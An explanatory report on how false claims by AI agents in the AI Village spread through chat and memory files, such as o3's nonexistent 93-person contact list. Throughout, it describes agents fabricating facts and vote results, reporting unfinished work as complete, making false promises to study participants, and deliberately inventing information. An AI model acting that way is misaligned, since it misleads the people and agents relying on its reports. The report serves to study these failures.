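# How hallucinated facts and actions spread among agents in the AI Village

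## What is the AI Village, and how do its agents share information?

The AI Village is a public experiment in which AI models, each with its own computer, pursue open-ended goals together for weeks at a time and talk to one another in a group chat. It has run since April 2025. Several times, an agent stated something false (that a contact list existed, that a charity had endorsed a project, that a computer was broken), and others accepted the claim, wrote it down and spent hours or days working from it.

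### Who runs it, and how it grew

AI Digest, a project that explains to the public what current AI systems can do, runs the Village. Sage is the nonprofit behind AI Digest, according to MATS's *AI Village*, a listing for a research mentorship with one of the staff. In April 2025, *Introducing the AI Village*, by AI Digest's founder Adam Binksmith, announced four agents whose first goal was to choose a charity and raise as much money for it as they could.

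An agent in the AI Village is one persistent instance of a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, with tools attached. It can click, type and run commands on a Linux computer connected to the open internet. It also has a Google account with email and documents and, in the later setup, an account on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Staff post a goal in the chat and then rarely intervene. By mid-2026 they sent a kickoff message and perhaps one to four steering messages in a week, so the agents largely have to correct one another.

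The first four models came from OpenAI and Anthropic. By 23 May 2025 the line-up was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and these four appear in the earliest of the episodes. They ran for only two hours each weekday because computing power was limited. *My pitch for the AI Village*, a fundraising appeal from that summer, put the cost of running them continuously at $400,000 a year.

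According to AI Digest's public timeline, the agents' working day grew to three hours on 18 July 2025 and four on 22 October, and three new models brought the group to seven on 18 August. Shoshannah Tekofsky counted ten agents for the last quarter of 2025 in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* (February 2026), a staff review of the first nine months. In June 2026 there were over 15 agents, still running for four hours a day. A later copy of the project's FAQ on the AI Village newsletter gives eight hours, from 9am to 5pm Pacific time. In late August 2026 the AI Village staff counted 27 agents, each a different model.

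The project numbers its days from 2 April 2025. It counts every calendar day, including weekends, when the agents rarely work, so Day 86 was 26 June 2025.

### One agent's working cycle

A language model can use only what fits in its context window, the limited amount of text and images it can process at once. Anything an agent needs to know about its own past in the Village must therefore be in its prompt. The cycle described below comes from *How the AI Village works* (Binksmith, June 2026).

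The prompt opens with text by the staff, which covers the agent's situation, its tools and a reminder of the current goal. The memory file, which the agent wrote for itself in earlier sessions, comes next. The prompt ends with recent chat messages from the other agents, the agent's latest actions on its computer, and the thoughts it had as it took them.

The agent replies with a single action, such as clicking at certain coordinates, typing a line or sending a message to the chat. The Village's server carries out the action, takes a screenshot and sends the agent a new prompt containing the screenshot. The agent then chooses its next action.

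After about 40 actions, the system prompts the agent to consolidate, or condense recent events into its memory file. The agent writes down what to keep from its current context, the server appends this note to the file, and a new session begins. The agent can still read the note in the new session, but it can no longer see much of what it saw and thought in the old one.

An agent's file would eventually fill its context window if it only grew, so the agent must rewrite the whole file in shorter form when it passes a set length. Staff ask the agent to keep as much as it can, and the system rejects a rewrite that is far too short. In AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026), staff describe this rewriting as uncommon in a message dated 25 May. That same day, the agent Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to cut a file of about 13,500 characters to about 4,000. It reported that the system had rejected the rewrite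 and required at least 7,500.

The next session starts from the file as it stands. Christine Kozobarich, an outside observer who had followed the daily runs, wrote about this step in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. She found that within a session, an agent that doubts its recollection can check its action log, and agents often do. After enough summaries, only the conclusion is left. An agent may then read in its file that it checked a document thoroughly, but not how it checked or what was still unclear.

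Agents also forget things. Binksmith gives the example of an agent that drops its Twitter account from its notes and never tweets again. To address this, the later setup includes a history search. The agent asks about a range of dates, and a second AI model reads the full chat transcript for that period and answers. This helps agents recover lost facts, but it is a weaker check on false ones, because the transcript also includes any false claims that agents made in the chat.

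### How the 2025 setup differed

The 40-action rule and the goal reminder are features of the Village in 2026. Binksmith described a looser arrangement in a summer 2025 interview for *The AI Village*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He said he believed an agent could add a line to its memory after each chat message or computer session. When the text grew too long, the agent compressed it. Staff gave the goal once, in the chat, and the standing instructions did not repeat it, so an agent in week four could learn its own task only from its notes or other agents' messages. When the interviewer asked what other tools the agents had, Binksmith did not mention a history search.

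The contact-list episode of May and June 2025 happened under this older arrangement. The change came between the interview and the staff message of May 2026. The episodes of autumn 2025 also fall in that period, so the 40-action cycle may not have applied to them.

In both versions, the agent that formed a belief also writes the record of it and later decides how to shorten that record. This matters for the spread of errors because nobody else checks an entry before it goes in. Binksmith pointed out to the Cognitive Revolution that compression can also correct errors, since an agent that has since learned that something was false, or has changed, can rewrite the line. If the agent hasn't learned this, compression can entrench the error.

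### The channels

An agent's prompt contains screenshots of its own computer and messages from the other agents, but not their screenshots. It has to rely on the others' accounts of what they did, unless they also left a page or file that it can open. One agent, DeepSeek-V3.2, cannot process images and sometimes has to ask others to do tasks that need a screen.

Information spreads fastest through the group chat. When the Village had four agents in one room, a single message reached all of them. Since then, the staff have usually split the chat into two rooms, one for the most capable model from each leading developer and one for the other agents.

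Agents also share information through documents, which are slower than chat but last longer. In the first months they wrote many Google Docs, often to pass on text they could have typed into the chat. When Binksmith told them this was inefficient, they banned Google Docs among themselves and switched to LibreOffice, an office program on their own machines, from which they could not share their documents. They also came to share information through GitHub code repositories, where they keep their projects, handoff notes and guides for newcomers. A false statement in one of these files does harm only if somebody opens it, and Kozobarich observed that the agents seldom go back and read them.

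The agents can email each other and people outside the Village. In autumn 2025 they became able to email strangers on their own initiative, and that winter the staff changed the agents' instructions to stop unsolicited messages. Under later rules, an agent must submit the recipient and text for approval before contacting a real person, but it may reply to people who wrote first.

An agent's memory file passes information to that agent's later sessions, but not directly to other agents. A claim in the file can last through a night, a weekend or a change of goal, and the agent can then post it in the chat again.

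For part of 2025, human visitors could also write in the chat. They helped agents that were stuck, sent them on errands and sometimes trolled them, so a false belief from those months may have started with a person. Sources disagree about when this ended. Binksmith's FAQ says the chat was open from April to August 2025. Tekofsky writes that the staff closed it midway through a merchandise-selling competition that ran from 26 June to mid-July, and describes July to September as a period without humans in the chat. Both accounts have it open in May and June. The chat didn't distinguish the people who ran the Village from other visitors, so the agents had to remember who was who. Claude Opus 4 at one point kept a list in its memory of which visitors were helpful and which it should not trust. By August 2026, a side Village of 11 agents was open to humans.

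### From a guess to a shared fact

An invented example illustrates four terms that recur below. An agent planning a book sale needs a room, and in its reasoning it writes that the library hall perhaps seats sixty, without having looked this up. When it summarizes its work at the end of the session, it writes "Library hall, seats 60" in its memory file. The next morning it reads that line and posts the figure in the chat. A second agent copies the figure into a shared spreadsheet, and a third sends out sixty invitations, although the hall seats only twenty-five.

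This summing-up is the consolidation, and in the example it dropped one word from the sentence. That turned an openly marked guess into a hallucination, which is a false statement that a model presents as fact without any source. The term implies nothing about intent, and the agent in the example did not mean to deceive anyone. Many hallucinations are stated as fact from the start, with no honest guess behind them.

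The next step was propagation, in which a claim passes from the agent that made it to others that repeat it, record it or act on it. The figure had always lacked provenance, meaning a record of where a claim came from and how somebody checked it. The word "perhaps" was the last hint of any. Without asking or looking it up, the second agent couldn't tell whether the figure came from the library's website or was made up. By the following morning, the first agent couldn't either. The agents rarely ask, for reasons covered later in this report.

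### What records survive

The Village keeps unusually complete records. Visitors to its website can replay past sessions and read the chat logs, along with each agent's memory file and reasoning. The available reasoning is often a summary of the model's chain of thought, the text it produces before it acts, and the summary may differ from that text.

AI Digest's *AI Village dataset* (2026) gives researchers a nearly complete export, which staff update about once a week. It contains about 123,000 chat messages, 165,000 memory entries and 1.14 million turns of computer use, with a screenshot for each turn. A changelog lists the dates of changes to prompts, tools and memory. In principle, researchers can compare what an agent wrote about a web page with the screenshot of the page it was viewing.

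Most published accounts of the episodes rely on less direct sources: staff posts, which select and interpret events; essays by observers such as Kozobarich; and the timeline's narratives of each goal, which a language model writes. The timeline labels these narratives as possibly inaccurate, and AI Digest says the model that wrote the dataset's summaries could not see inside the computer sessions. The dataset also omits the exact prompts, though AI Digest may release them separately to vetted researchers. To learn what information an agent had when it accepted a claim, a reader has to reconstruct the prompt from the memory entries, chat and screenshots of that hour.

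## How did a contact list that never existed occupy every agent?

In June 2025, the four agents then in the Village spent about eight hours of running time looking for a list of 93 contacts that never existed. They were organizing a live event in San Francisco and needed to find a hundred guests.

The agents had raised about $2,000 for charity that spring, and the staff let them choose what to do next. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, a staff write-up from July 2025, they wanted to write an interactive story together. The staff hinted that this was a modest goal for a team of advanced language models, so the agents combined the story with a suggestion from Twitter to hold an event for 100 people.

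The agents began work on 16 May, Day 45. In the first hours, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that left the Village within days, wrote the whole story in the chat. The agents called it *Resonance*, and the audience would vote at three points on what the hero should do.

Finding a venue was much harder. o3 took charge of the search and worked from a budget it had made up. In 26 days it sent one email to a venue, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet sent three and Claude Opus 4 sent four. One venue cost $7,500. An Oakland library had a free room but closed at 5:30pm, and the agents had planned to start at 7pm, according to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, the page on this goal in the project's machine-written timeline. In the end Binksmith, who posts in the chat as "adam", told them to stop looking, pick a public park and focus on getting people to come. o3 chose Dolores Park,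 and the agents settled on the evening of 18 June.

Sonnet then made a sign-up form and began to advertise the event on Twitter.

### An instruction and an empty file

According to the staff's account, o3 then brought up a mailing list of 93 people. It had no such list, and AI Digest could see no reason for the claim. o3 also referred to its "personal alumni slack", a private chat group for former classmates, which didn't exist either. A single message to a real list of that size would have invited nearly the whole crowd.

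o3 told Sonnet to look the list up. If Sonnet had searched and reported that it found nothing, the matter might have ended there. Instead, Sonnet took the message as an instruction to create a file. It made an empty one and named it "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93".

Agents in the Village seldom refused this kind of request. AI Digest's *o3*, a profile of the agent, covers 192 requests that o3 made of other agents between April and November 2025. The others agreed to 96% of them and carried out 71%. o3 also had some authority during the event because it had put itself in charge of the group, as Tekofsky writes in *What Do We Tell the Humans?*. But o3 itself agreed to all 51 requests that other agents made of it, so the agents taking orders from o3 were not the only ones who readily agreed.

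Sonnet's file made the false claim harder to dismiss. Until then, the only evidence for the list had been o3's word. Now an agent that searched for the list could find a document with the right title, including the right number. The title also contained the word "export", which normally means data copied from another program. An agent that opened the file and saw nothing could conclude either that nobody had ever filled it or that its contents had gone missing. All four agents acted as if the contents had gone missing.

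The agents had run into a similar problem a few weeks earlier. When o4-mini, an OpenAI model that spent only a few days in the Village, tried to share the draft of *Resonance*, nobody could find it in Google Drive. The text did exist, but in fragments spread over several documents. When the agents couldn't find the guest list in Google Drive either, they may have thought it was the same problem again.

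### The search and the fingerprints

Sonnet, Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 itself spent hours searching Google Drive for a CSV file (a table stored as plain text).

The claim seems to have changed as the agents searched. In the staff's account, o3 started with a mailing list. In the timeline, the agents talk about a contact list they had compiled themselves. By Day 73, when Binksmith wrote to them about it, they believed that people had filled in their sign-up form and that the responses had been lost. Some of this variation may come from the people and the model telling the story. But if the agents came to connect the 93 names with their own form, they had given the list a new origin, more believable than o3's old classmates.

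According to the timeline, the only source for this detail, o3 reported SHA-256 hashes for files that were not there. SHA-256 is a standard calculation that turns a file of any size into a 64-character fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one, so people use these fingerprints to check that a copy matches the original.

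Calculating a file's hash requires its contents, so anyone who posts a hash is in effect claiming to have had the file. The other agents could not tell whether o3 had calculated the hash or made it up, because checking it meant recalculating it from the same file, which they did not have. The hash still made the missing list sound better documented.

The hashes fit o3's writing style. AI Digest's profile describes its messages as full of exact times and the codes programmers use to identify versions of their work. Months later, during a project on poverty, o3 routinely attached SHA-256 hashes to bundles of evidence.

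This part of the story needs some caution because the model that wrote the timeline could read o3's chat posts but could not see whether o3 had run the calculation. One innocent explanation is that o3 hashed an empty file. Every empty file has the same SHA-256 hash, which begins with e3b0c442, so a researcher with the chat log could test this by comparing that hash with the characters o3 posted.

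### What people told them

Several human visitors told the agents repeatedly in the chat that the file did not exist and never had. The agents went on searching.

The agents had some reason to be wary of visitors' messages. During the same goal, some people in the chat had reminded them that they had no budget and offered to make phone calls for them. Others had asked for emails about budgies, urged them to look at cat pictures or pushed a text about liberating AI. A stranger's denial also contradicted three colleagues and the agent's own notes. Binksmith told The Cognitive Revolution shortly after the event that o3's inventions could "poison the well", because the other agents put them in their memories.

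On Day 73 (13 June), Binksmith stepped in after hearing that the agents thought their form had received responses that were now lost. "I'm here to let you know categorically that this is incorrect," he wrote. He told them he thought they remembered the responses because one agent had hallucinated them and all the agents had recorded them.

That last sentence explained why the list was in the agents' memory files, which a bare denial would not have done. An agent told only that the list never existed would find that statement contradicted by an entry it had written itself. Binksmith also warned the agents that the agreement among their four memories proved nothing, since all four had the same source. He did not name o3 in the message. That attribution comes from the staff's later accounts.

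It is less clear whether this message ended the search. AI Digest reports, without crediting anyone in particular, that the agents gave up after four days and recognized that the list had never existed. The timing fits if the search took place in the week of Binksmith's message, which is the more likely of two possible dates for the search.

### The substitutes

After the visitors' corrections, the agents also tried to replace the contact list they thought they had lost. Opus searched its own mailbox for addresses to "rebuild" the file. Its new mailing list consisted of the agents themselves and the Village's helpdesk, the staff address they wrote to when locked out of an account.

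Sonnet compiled a similar list and added contact addresses for three venues, probably the three it had written to when looking for a room. o3 eventually added some media outlets in the San Francisco area.

None of this was much use for inviting guests. The agents already knew about the event, the venues had no reason to attend, and the media outlets could at best advertise it. But Opus could have taken the results as good evidence that the original contacts had never existed. If 93 people had been in touch with the agents, some of them should have turned up in somebody's mailbox, and Opus found only its colleagues and the helpdesk.

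The substitute lists might also have prolonged the error. Each was a real file of real addresses, so an agent could later have found one and mistaken it for all or part of the recovered original. No published account describes this happening, or anyone sending an invitation to the rebuilt lists.

### When it happened

AI Digest's two accounts differ on when the search happened. In the staff's recap, o3 invents the list after the agents have chosen a park and made a sign-up form. In the timeline, the list appears under Day 63 (3 June), a week before the Day 70 entry in which Binksmith tells the agents to use a park.

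The later date is more likely. The timeline's entry for Day 63 quotes a message Binksmith sent later, on Day 73. The entry for Day 76 includes Larissa Schiavo volunteering to host the event, but she writes in *PRIMARY HOPE*, her account of the evening, that she first saw the agents' request on 17 June, which was Day 77. The model that wrote the timeline apparently grouped related events under each entry's start time.

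Binksmith's message also supports this. He was addressing a belief about responses to a sign-up form, which Sonnet made only after the group had a park, according to the staff's account.

The dates also match the staff's statement that the agents searched for four days straight. Day 70 was a Tuesday, and the timeline puts the instruction about the park near the start of that day's session. Binksmith's message about the list came that Friday, so the period covers four sessions.

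Some doubts remain. According to the staff recap, the agents dropped the venue search "by day 20", which would be Day 64 if counted in calendar days from the start of the goal. Counted the same way, the recap's 26 days of venue emails would end on Day 70. The timeline's label for Day 63 also includes a time, 18:47, so the model presumably based the label on something in the log at that point.

An agent may have first mentioned 93 contacts on Day 63, and the idea may have stayed in the memory files for a week before the serious search began. In that case, the false belief lasted nine working days up to Binksmith's message. Alternatively, the four-day search may have run from Day 63 to Day 66, also a Tuesday to a Friday, and his message may have been about a relapse. Each chat message in the transcript in AI Digest's dataset has a timestamp, so searching the transcript for the number 93 should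 settle the question.

### What the search cost

Tekofsky estimates that every agent lost more than eight hours. This agrees with the four days in the recap, because the Village ran for two hours a day at the time.

The whole goal took 48 hours, with two hours on each of the 24 weekdays from 16 May to 18 June, so the eight-hour search took up one-sixth of it. Binksmith recalled a rougher figure of 60 hours on the podcast, which would lower the share to about 13%. Across the four agents, the search took 32 hours of work. Binksmith estimated that running the models cost about $3,000 a month, so the search's four sessions would have cost roughly $550.

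These totals assume that the agents did nothing else during the four sessions, which is doubtful. The timeline's entry for Day 71 describes a long struggle with the sign-up form. The agents made several versions, none of which the public could open, and o3 kept posting links with the end cut off. After dozens of attempts, visitors taught the agents to paste a link with Ctrl-V instead of typing it from memory. If the later dates are right, this struggle happened on the second day of the search. Eight hours is therefore a better estimate of how long the episode lasted than of how much work the agents lost.

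The later dates also make the loss more serious than one-sixth suggests. The agents were not told until Day 70 to stop worrying about venues and find guests. That left seven working days, including Day 70 and the day of the event, and the search ran through four of them.

Over the same weeks, the agents neglected files that did exist. Gemini had made illustrations for *Resonance* with an image generator, and they were far better than the drawings the group ended up using. It tried to post one in the chat as a long string of text, which the chat cut off. It then emailed one image to all the other agents, who ignored it. Gemini gave up and seemed to forget about the pictures, and the staff found them on its hard drive after the event. AI Digest compared the two cases and wrote that it was still working out why some information entered the agents' collective memory and some did not.

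### The event took place anyway

Two days before the event, on Day 76, the agents thought nobody had signed up. Opus then opened the sign-up form and found eight real responses.

Looking at the form had always been a simple check. It would have shown the agents how many guests they could count on, though it would not have disproved their belief in 93 lost responses, since lost responses would not appear there. The form also listed real people they could write to. Opus emailed two people who had signed up and asked whether they would run the evening on site, and both agreed.

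Sonnet had found a volunteer faster by asking on Twitter. Schiavo worked with Eleos AI Research, an organization that studies whether AI systems could be conscious or have interests that matter morally. She offered to help, and Sonnet replied within 15 minutes. It told her to expect 20 to 25 people and promised a detailed step-by-step guide. She never received the guide. Less than an hour before the start, she got a set of slides with the story, two posters and a QR code that did not work.

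She began reading at 7:05pm. After the audience's first vote, the next part of the story made no sense, and the agents fixed the slides while people waited. The audience then kept voting until the end of the story, where the hero awakened the hidden powers of the whole city.

The staff counted 23 attendees, less than a quarter of the target, while Schiavo and the timeline both give about 25. Both figures are close to what Sonnet had told Schiavo to expect. It is hard to say how many more people would have come if the agents had spent those four days on publicity. Most attendees were friends or acquaintances of Schiavo's, though one guest told her they had flown in from Austin, Texas. Much of the turnout may therefore have depended on which human answered Sonnet's tweet.

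After the reading, the agents decided to thank Schiavo with food, and she asked for cheese pizza. They tried one delivery site after another but had no credit card. Meanwhile, a man from a nearby running group offered the audience some of his group's leftover cheese pizzas. One of the guests confirmed the coincidence to Opus in the chat, writing, "You didn't order anything." An agent could easily have recorded the pizzas as a successful order.

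## What else did agents invent, and were they lying?

The contact list was the most damaging of several things that agents made up while planning the event in San Francisco. o3 also invented a budget, a telephone and the result of a vote, and o4-mini described a manuscript it had never opened. Over the following months, agents reported work they had not done. The other agents believed some of these claims, checked some and ignored the rest.

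### A budget, a telephone and a vote

Claude 3.7 Sonnet relied most visibly on o3's invented budget. It was already negotiating with a venue by email when it learned the price, and the agents then turned to free venues. AI Digest gives no figure for the budget and does not say which other agents recorded it in their memory files. The idea that the group could pay for things may predate o3's search, since AI Digest's timeline lists "imaginary credit cards" among the distractions of 12 to 15 May, just before the goal began.

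o3's claim to have a phone had less effect. The Oakland library had not answered the agents' emails, so Claude Opus 4 decided that somebody would have to call. The agents could not speak or hear. Opus recognized that it could not make the call, and Sonnet emailed the staff to ask them to call instead. o3 insisted that it had a phone the whole team could rely on. Ten minutes after Sonnet's email, a visitor in the chat offered to call, and later pointed out that the agents could book the room online.

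AI Digest lists the phone among the inventions that made progress harder for everyone, but it also reports that Opus and Sonnet looked for other ways to call. The agents also tried to open accounts with Zoom, Google Voice, TextNow and Twilio in case they needed to call other venues. They would have had no reason to do this if they had believed o3 had a phone. Opus and Sonnet could compare o3's claim with what they knew about their own abilities, but they could have checked the budget only by asking the staff.

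The vote was on whether o3 should stay as leader, and it began when visitors urged the agents to hold an election. Sonnet voted for o3, Opus voted against, and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed the vote because it was stuck in a computer session. o3 concluded that it should stay on by default and wrote a list of pros and cons that favored this. Visitors then encouraged a public vote. When they asked for the result, o3 reported one in its own favor without checking the count, according to Tekofsky. Sonnet, which had supported o3 in the first round, looked up the numbers and found that 9 of 13 votes were against o3. o3 then gave up the position.

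No published account mentions an agent acting on o3's version of the result, which may not have lasted long. On Day 79, the day after the event, the agents reviewed 13 responses to a feedback survey, according to *Holiday*, AI Digest's machine-written page on the break that followed. The matching number suggests the public vote was a question in that survey. During the same break, the group set up rotating leadership.

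o4-mini's invention met a challenge on the day it appeared. The agent joined on 22 May and soon began telling the others about the master draft of *Resonance*. It put the draft at 4,500 words, or 8,000 with all the branches, as AI Digest's *o4-mini* recounts. No such draft existed, only the scattered fragments. Binksmith wrote in the chat, "I think you're making a bunch of stuff up," and warned that this would confuse the other agents. o4-mini apologized for presenting assumptions as facts and then admitted that it had no filename for the draft.

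The correction seems to have reached o4-mini's notes, because its last memory file describes the task as consolidating "narrative fragments". Claude Opus 4 replaced o4-mini the next day. The published record doesn't show any other agent repeating the word counts. The timeline dates the exchange to Day 48, but o4-mini arrived on Day 51, so the later date must be right.

### Work that agents reported as finished

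A false completion is a report that a task is done when it is not. The largest known example comes from July and August 2025, when the agents designed tests for open-ended work and then took them. Claude Opus 4 claimed to have completed more than 50 tests. Tekofsky says the true number was a fraction of that but gives no figure. Opus had written descriptions of documents instead of doing the work, and had built web pages whose buttons did nothing. It once made a superficial attempt to test such a page, gave up, reported success and listed extra features that the page did not have.

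Claude 3.7 Sonnet made similar claims during the same goal. It reported that it had successfully programmed a controller for wheeled robots, although it had run no tests and had no robot.

o3 had put itself in charge of the group's master scoresheet and logged everyone's progress there, so Opus's claims may well have entered a shared document. The accounts do not show whether o3 checked them, or whether any agent planned its own work around them. The claims did spread to AI Digest's website. AI Digest's *Design the AI Village benchmark for open-ended goal pursuit*, a page that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote, presents the 50 tests as finished and gives a total of about 95 for the whole group, more than half of them Opus's. It also praises Sonnet's "autonomous robotics OS", which was probably the untested controller. Another machine-written page, AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4*, raises the count to 52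 and repeats Opus's boast of a "100% success rate".

The same thing happened after the games competition of 18 to 22 August. Claude Opus 4.1 claimed to be winning at mahjong, but Tekofsky found that it had never matched a single piece. AI Digest's *Complete as many games as you can in a week!*, also machine-written, names Opus 4.1 the likely winner of the competition, partly for finishing Mahjongg Solitaire. Binksmith, in *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants*, says that none of the agents won a game. Tekofsky's later review credits Claude Opus 4 with one skillful win. The two staff accounts therefore disagree, but neither says that Opus 4.1 won at mahjong.

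A false report of a win could have influenced which games other agents played that week, because they often chose games that someone else had said they were beating. The record doesn't show whether any agent tried mahjong because of Opus 4.1's claim.

In the merchandise competition earlier that summer, each agent ran its own shop, so the agents had less reason to rely on each other. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported that it had sent outreach emails and had landing pages on Instagram and Google. A fan wrote to tell it that none of this had happened. AI Digest's *Create your own merch store* gives a slightly different account, in which Sonnet's emails bounced because it had sent them to influencer.jp, which was not a real domain, and its Google advertising campaign never launched. These may have been separate batches of emails. In both accounts the marketing reached nobody, and Sonnet was the agent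 most likely to suffer, because it had no reason to redo work it thought it had finished.

Claude Opus 4 was meanwhile publishing articles about a mystery 38.5% discount in its own shop. o3, which had an incentive to check because it was a competitor, went through the checkout, found no discount and published an article debunking the claim. But o3 was no more reliable about its own shop. Tekofsky's *The Persona-lities of the AI Village* lists merchandise sales among the things o3 made up, and the machine-written page on the competition records no sales for o3. No account establishes whether the claimed discount led customers to buy anything from Opus.

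### Promises to people in a study

In September 2025, the staff asked the agents to design and run an experiment on human participants. The agents chose to study how far people trust recommendations from AI. Claude 3.7 Sonnet imagined rooms and time slots for in-person sessions and made a screening form that promised volunteers more than the agents could deliver. According to Tekofsky's *Research Robots*, the staff feared that the design would mislead participants about payment, confidentiality and ethics approval, so they sent three messages to prevent this.

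GPT-5 separately built a survey that contained false promises of payment and an ethics review board. It never shared the survey with the other agents or any participant, so nobody could have relied on it. That also makes it hard to trace the promises from one agent to another. Both agents may have imitated the consent forms of real studies, which routinely contain such lines, or drawn on the plan that GPT-5 had proposed to the group at the start.

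The promise of confidentiality got as far as the agents' study materials. On Day 168, a staff member named Zak pointed out that the agents could not keep it because the Village is public, according to AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment*. The agents removed the promise and added a warning that anyone could read the responses. It is unclear whether any of the 39 eventual participants had answered before then.

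The agents also relied on a part of the experiment that did not exist. Their design called for different participants to see different versions. Claude Opus 4.1's survey asked for the last digit of each person's birth year to assign them to a version, but nobody had built the step that made the assignment. Opus, Sonnet and Gemini all tested a pilot of the survey without noticing. Opus found out on Day 171, when it exported the data, and the agents could no longer do the analysis they had planned. The accounts include no quote from an agent claiming that the assignment worked, so this may have been a shared oversight rather than a false report.

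Newer models still have some of these habits. Tekofsky judged the agents of late 2025 more truthful than those of early 2025. But when agents competed to be the best assistant in the summer of 2026, they voted unanimously for Claude Opus 4.8, largely because they had noticed Gemini 3.5 Flash repeatedly fabricating facts, according to AI Digest's *Compete to be the best AI Assistant!*.

### Two hypotheses about o3

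o3 made up more than any other agent in the 2025 group, and Tekofsky offers two guesses about why. She calls one of them placeholder expansion. It starts with a sensible stopgap, like a web designer who types an invented name into a form to see how the page will look. The trouble comes later, if somebody forgets that the name was invented.

The staff saw the start of this process when they gave o3 an empty memory file and asked it to open a Twitter account. o3 got stuck and proposed a placeholder name and password. If it then saved the name in its memory, a later consolidation could drop the remark that the name was a placeholder. Tekofsky thinks this is most likely what happens.

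To test the idea, the staff compared how often o3 and the other models invented placeholder data and then forgot that it was fake. Tekofsky reports that o3 did this "a lot" and that none of the other agents had the habit. She gives no counts, number of trials or rule for deciding that an agent had forgotten, so readers can't judge the size of the difference. It is also unclear whether the whole comparison used fresh memory files or drew partly on the agents' ordinary history.

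o3's memory was empty when it invented the Twitter name, and again when the staff asked several fresh agents to make a personal website and o3 made up a person called Alex Doe. This points to the model as the source of the inventions, rather than notes built up over months in the Village. These runs were too short to show o3 forgetting that it had made something up. In another case, o3 recorded in its memory that it had created "synthetic" data after failing to find the real data, so at that point its notes still identified the data as made up.

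An experiment outside the Village shows how easily such a label can get lost. *How summarization loses safety signal depends on the model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test in which models repeatedly summarized texts under tightening word limits. Each text contained a fact that mattered for safety, such as that a safety filter had been disabled. With GPT-4o-mini, the share of these facts that remained fell from 100% to 25%, almost always because a summary left the fact out. The tightest limit was 20 words, while a Village memory file runs to thousands, so the rate in the Village could be very different.

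Tekofsky's other hypothesis is that o3 treats itself by default as the agent in charge of whatever needs doing. During the human-participant study, the survey service Typeform allowed only ten free responses, so the agents needed the staff to upgrade the account. o3 insisted that the account was its own, but according to the timeline, the group was confused about who owned it until the agents shared screenshots showing that it belonged to Claude Opus 4.1. Zak then upgraded the correct account.

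Other agents sometimes helped create the impression. GPT-4.1, which left on 22 May, listed o3 as "Venue/logistics owner" in its memory file (AI Digest, *GPT-4.1*). An agent that other agents treat as the owner of one job might easily assume that it owns the next one too.

Tekofsky writes that o3 seemed to strategize to gain or keep power. That fits the vote, but it doesn't fit other evidence well. o3 stepped down once Sonnet had found the real count, and it agreed to every request from other agents. As keeper of the benchmark scoresheet, it mainly spent days scrolling through old versions of the spreadsheet.

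Placeholder expansion cannot easily explain the vote either. o3 made up the result when visitors asked for it, which left no time for a harmless placeholder to turn into a false memory. Placeholder expansion is a more plausible explanation for the budget and the 93 contacts, if o3 at first marked them as placeholders. No published source shows that it did. A search of o3's memory entries from May and June 2025 in AI Digest's dataset might settle this.

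### Did the agents mean to deceive anyone?

Lying means saying something you believe is false in order to mislead. Village staff looked for this by reading the agents' reasoning. Tekofsky wrote in November 2025 that, after running 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours, they had not noticed any case in which an agent stated an intention to lie and then lied.

A larger search, however, found that at least some of the Village's false statements were deliberate. Tekofsky reported in February 2026 that the staff had reviewed 109,000 summaries of agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate information and then did so. The agents gave fake web addresses or reported actions they never took.

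The count works out to about one case per 1,700 summaries, but this is not a rate of lying, because much of an agent's reasoning is about where to click or what to type and involves no claim to anyone. Calculating a meaningful rate would require the number of false statements that agents made, which the staff have not published.

The count of 64 may also be too low. The staff read summaries of the reasoning, which can omit a motive just as they can omit a disabled safety filter. Even the full reasoning may not mention the motive, because an agent can invent a figure without first writing that it is about to.

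But some of the 64 may not be lies. An agent that decides to use a made-up web address until it finds the real one has stated an intention to fabricate, but may not intend to fool anyone. o3's placeholders would fit that description. Tekofsky's review does not divide the cases by agent or episode, so we can't tell from it whether o3's vote result or Opus's 50 tests are among them.

Researchers can see intent more clearly in an experiment they control. In *When Agents Lie*, a paper on three leading models playing repeated games, each agent wrote a private plan, announced publicly what it would do, and then acted. When an agent broke its word, the researchers could check whether it had planned to. In the games with the most deception, the agent had planned it more than 90% of the time. In the Village, nobody asks an agent for its private view of the facts before it posts a claim, so there is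 often nothing to compare the claim with.

Some philosophers define deception in ways that avoid this problem. *AI deception*, a paper hosted by Ruhr University Bochum, discusses two such definitions from 2025. Tarsney counts a statement as deceptive if it tends to move the listener's beliefs away from those she would hold with all the relevant information and enough time to think. o4-mini's word count and o3's vote result both meet this test. Dung's stricter definition requires that the behavior occur because the false belief helps the system reach its goals. The vote result plausibly qualifies, since it would have kept o3 in charge. Inventing Alex Doe does not obviously qualify, because o3 had nothing apparent to gain from it.

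The cause of a false claim often makes no difference to the person or agent who receives it. A volunteer may agree to join a study because the consent form says an ethics board approved it, whether the agent lied about the board or copied the line from other consent forms. *New sources of inaccuracy?*, a commentary in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, treats AI hallucinations as a form of misinformation for this reason. It opens with the example of a Google search summary that presented an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers as fact, though Google did not intend to mislead anyone.

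Intent matters more for finding the error. o4-mini withdrew its word counts when Binksmith pressed it on whether it had seen the draft. An agent that wanted to deceive him could have made up a filename instead, and one that had forgotten inventing the draft might have repeated the claim in good faith, with its own memory file as support. Binksmith could have caught the error in all three cases by asking to see the draft.

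## How did a charity's rejection become an endorsement?

In late October 2025, several agents told charities that Heifer International, an American anti-poverty organization, had approved a tool they had built and was using it around the world. Heifer had turned them down twice. Unlike o3's invented list of 93 contacts, this claim began with real emails, so we can see what each agent added.

### A tool in search of users

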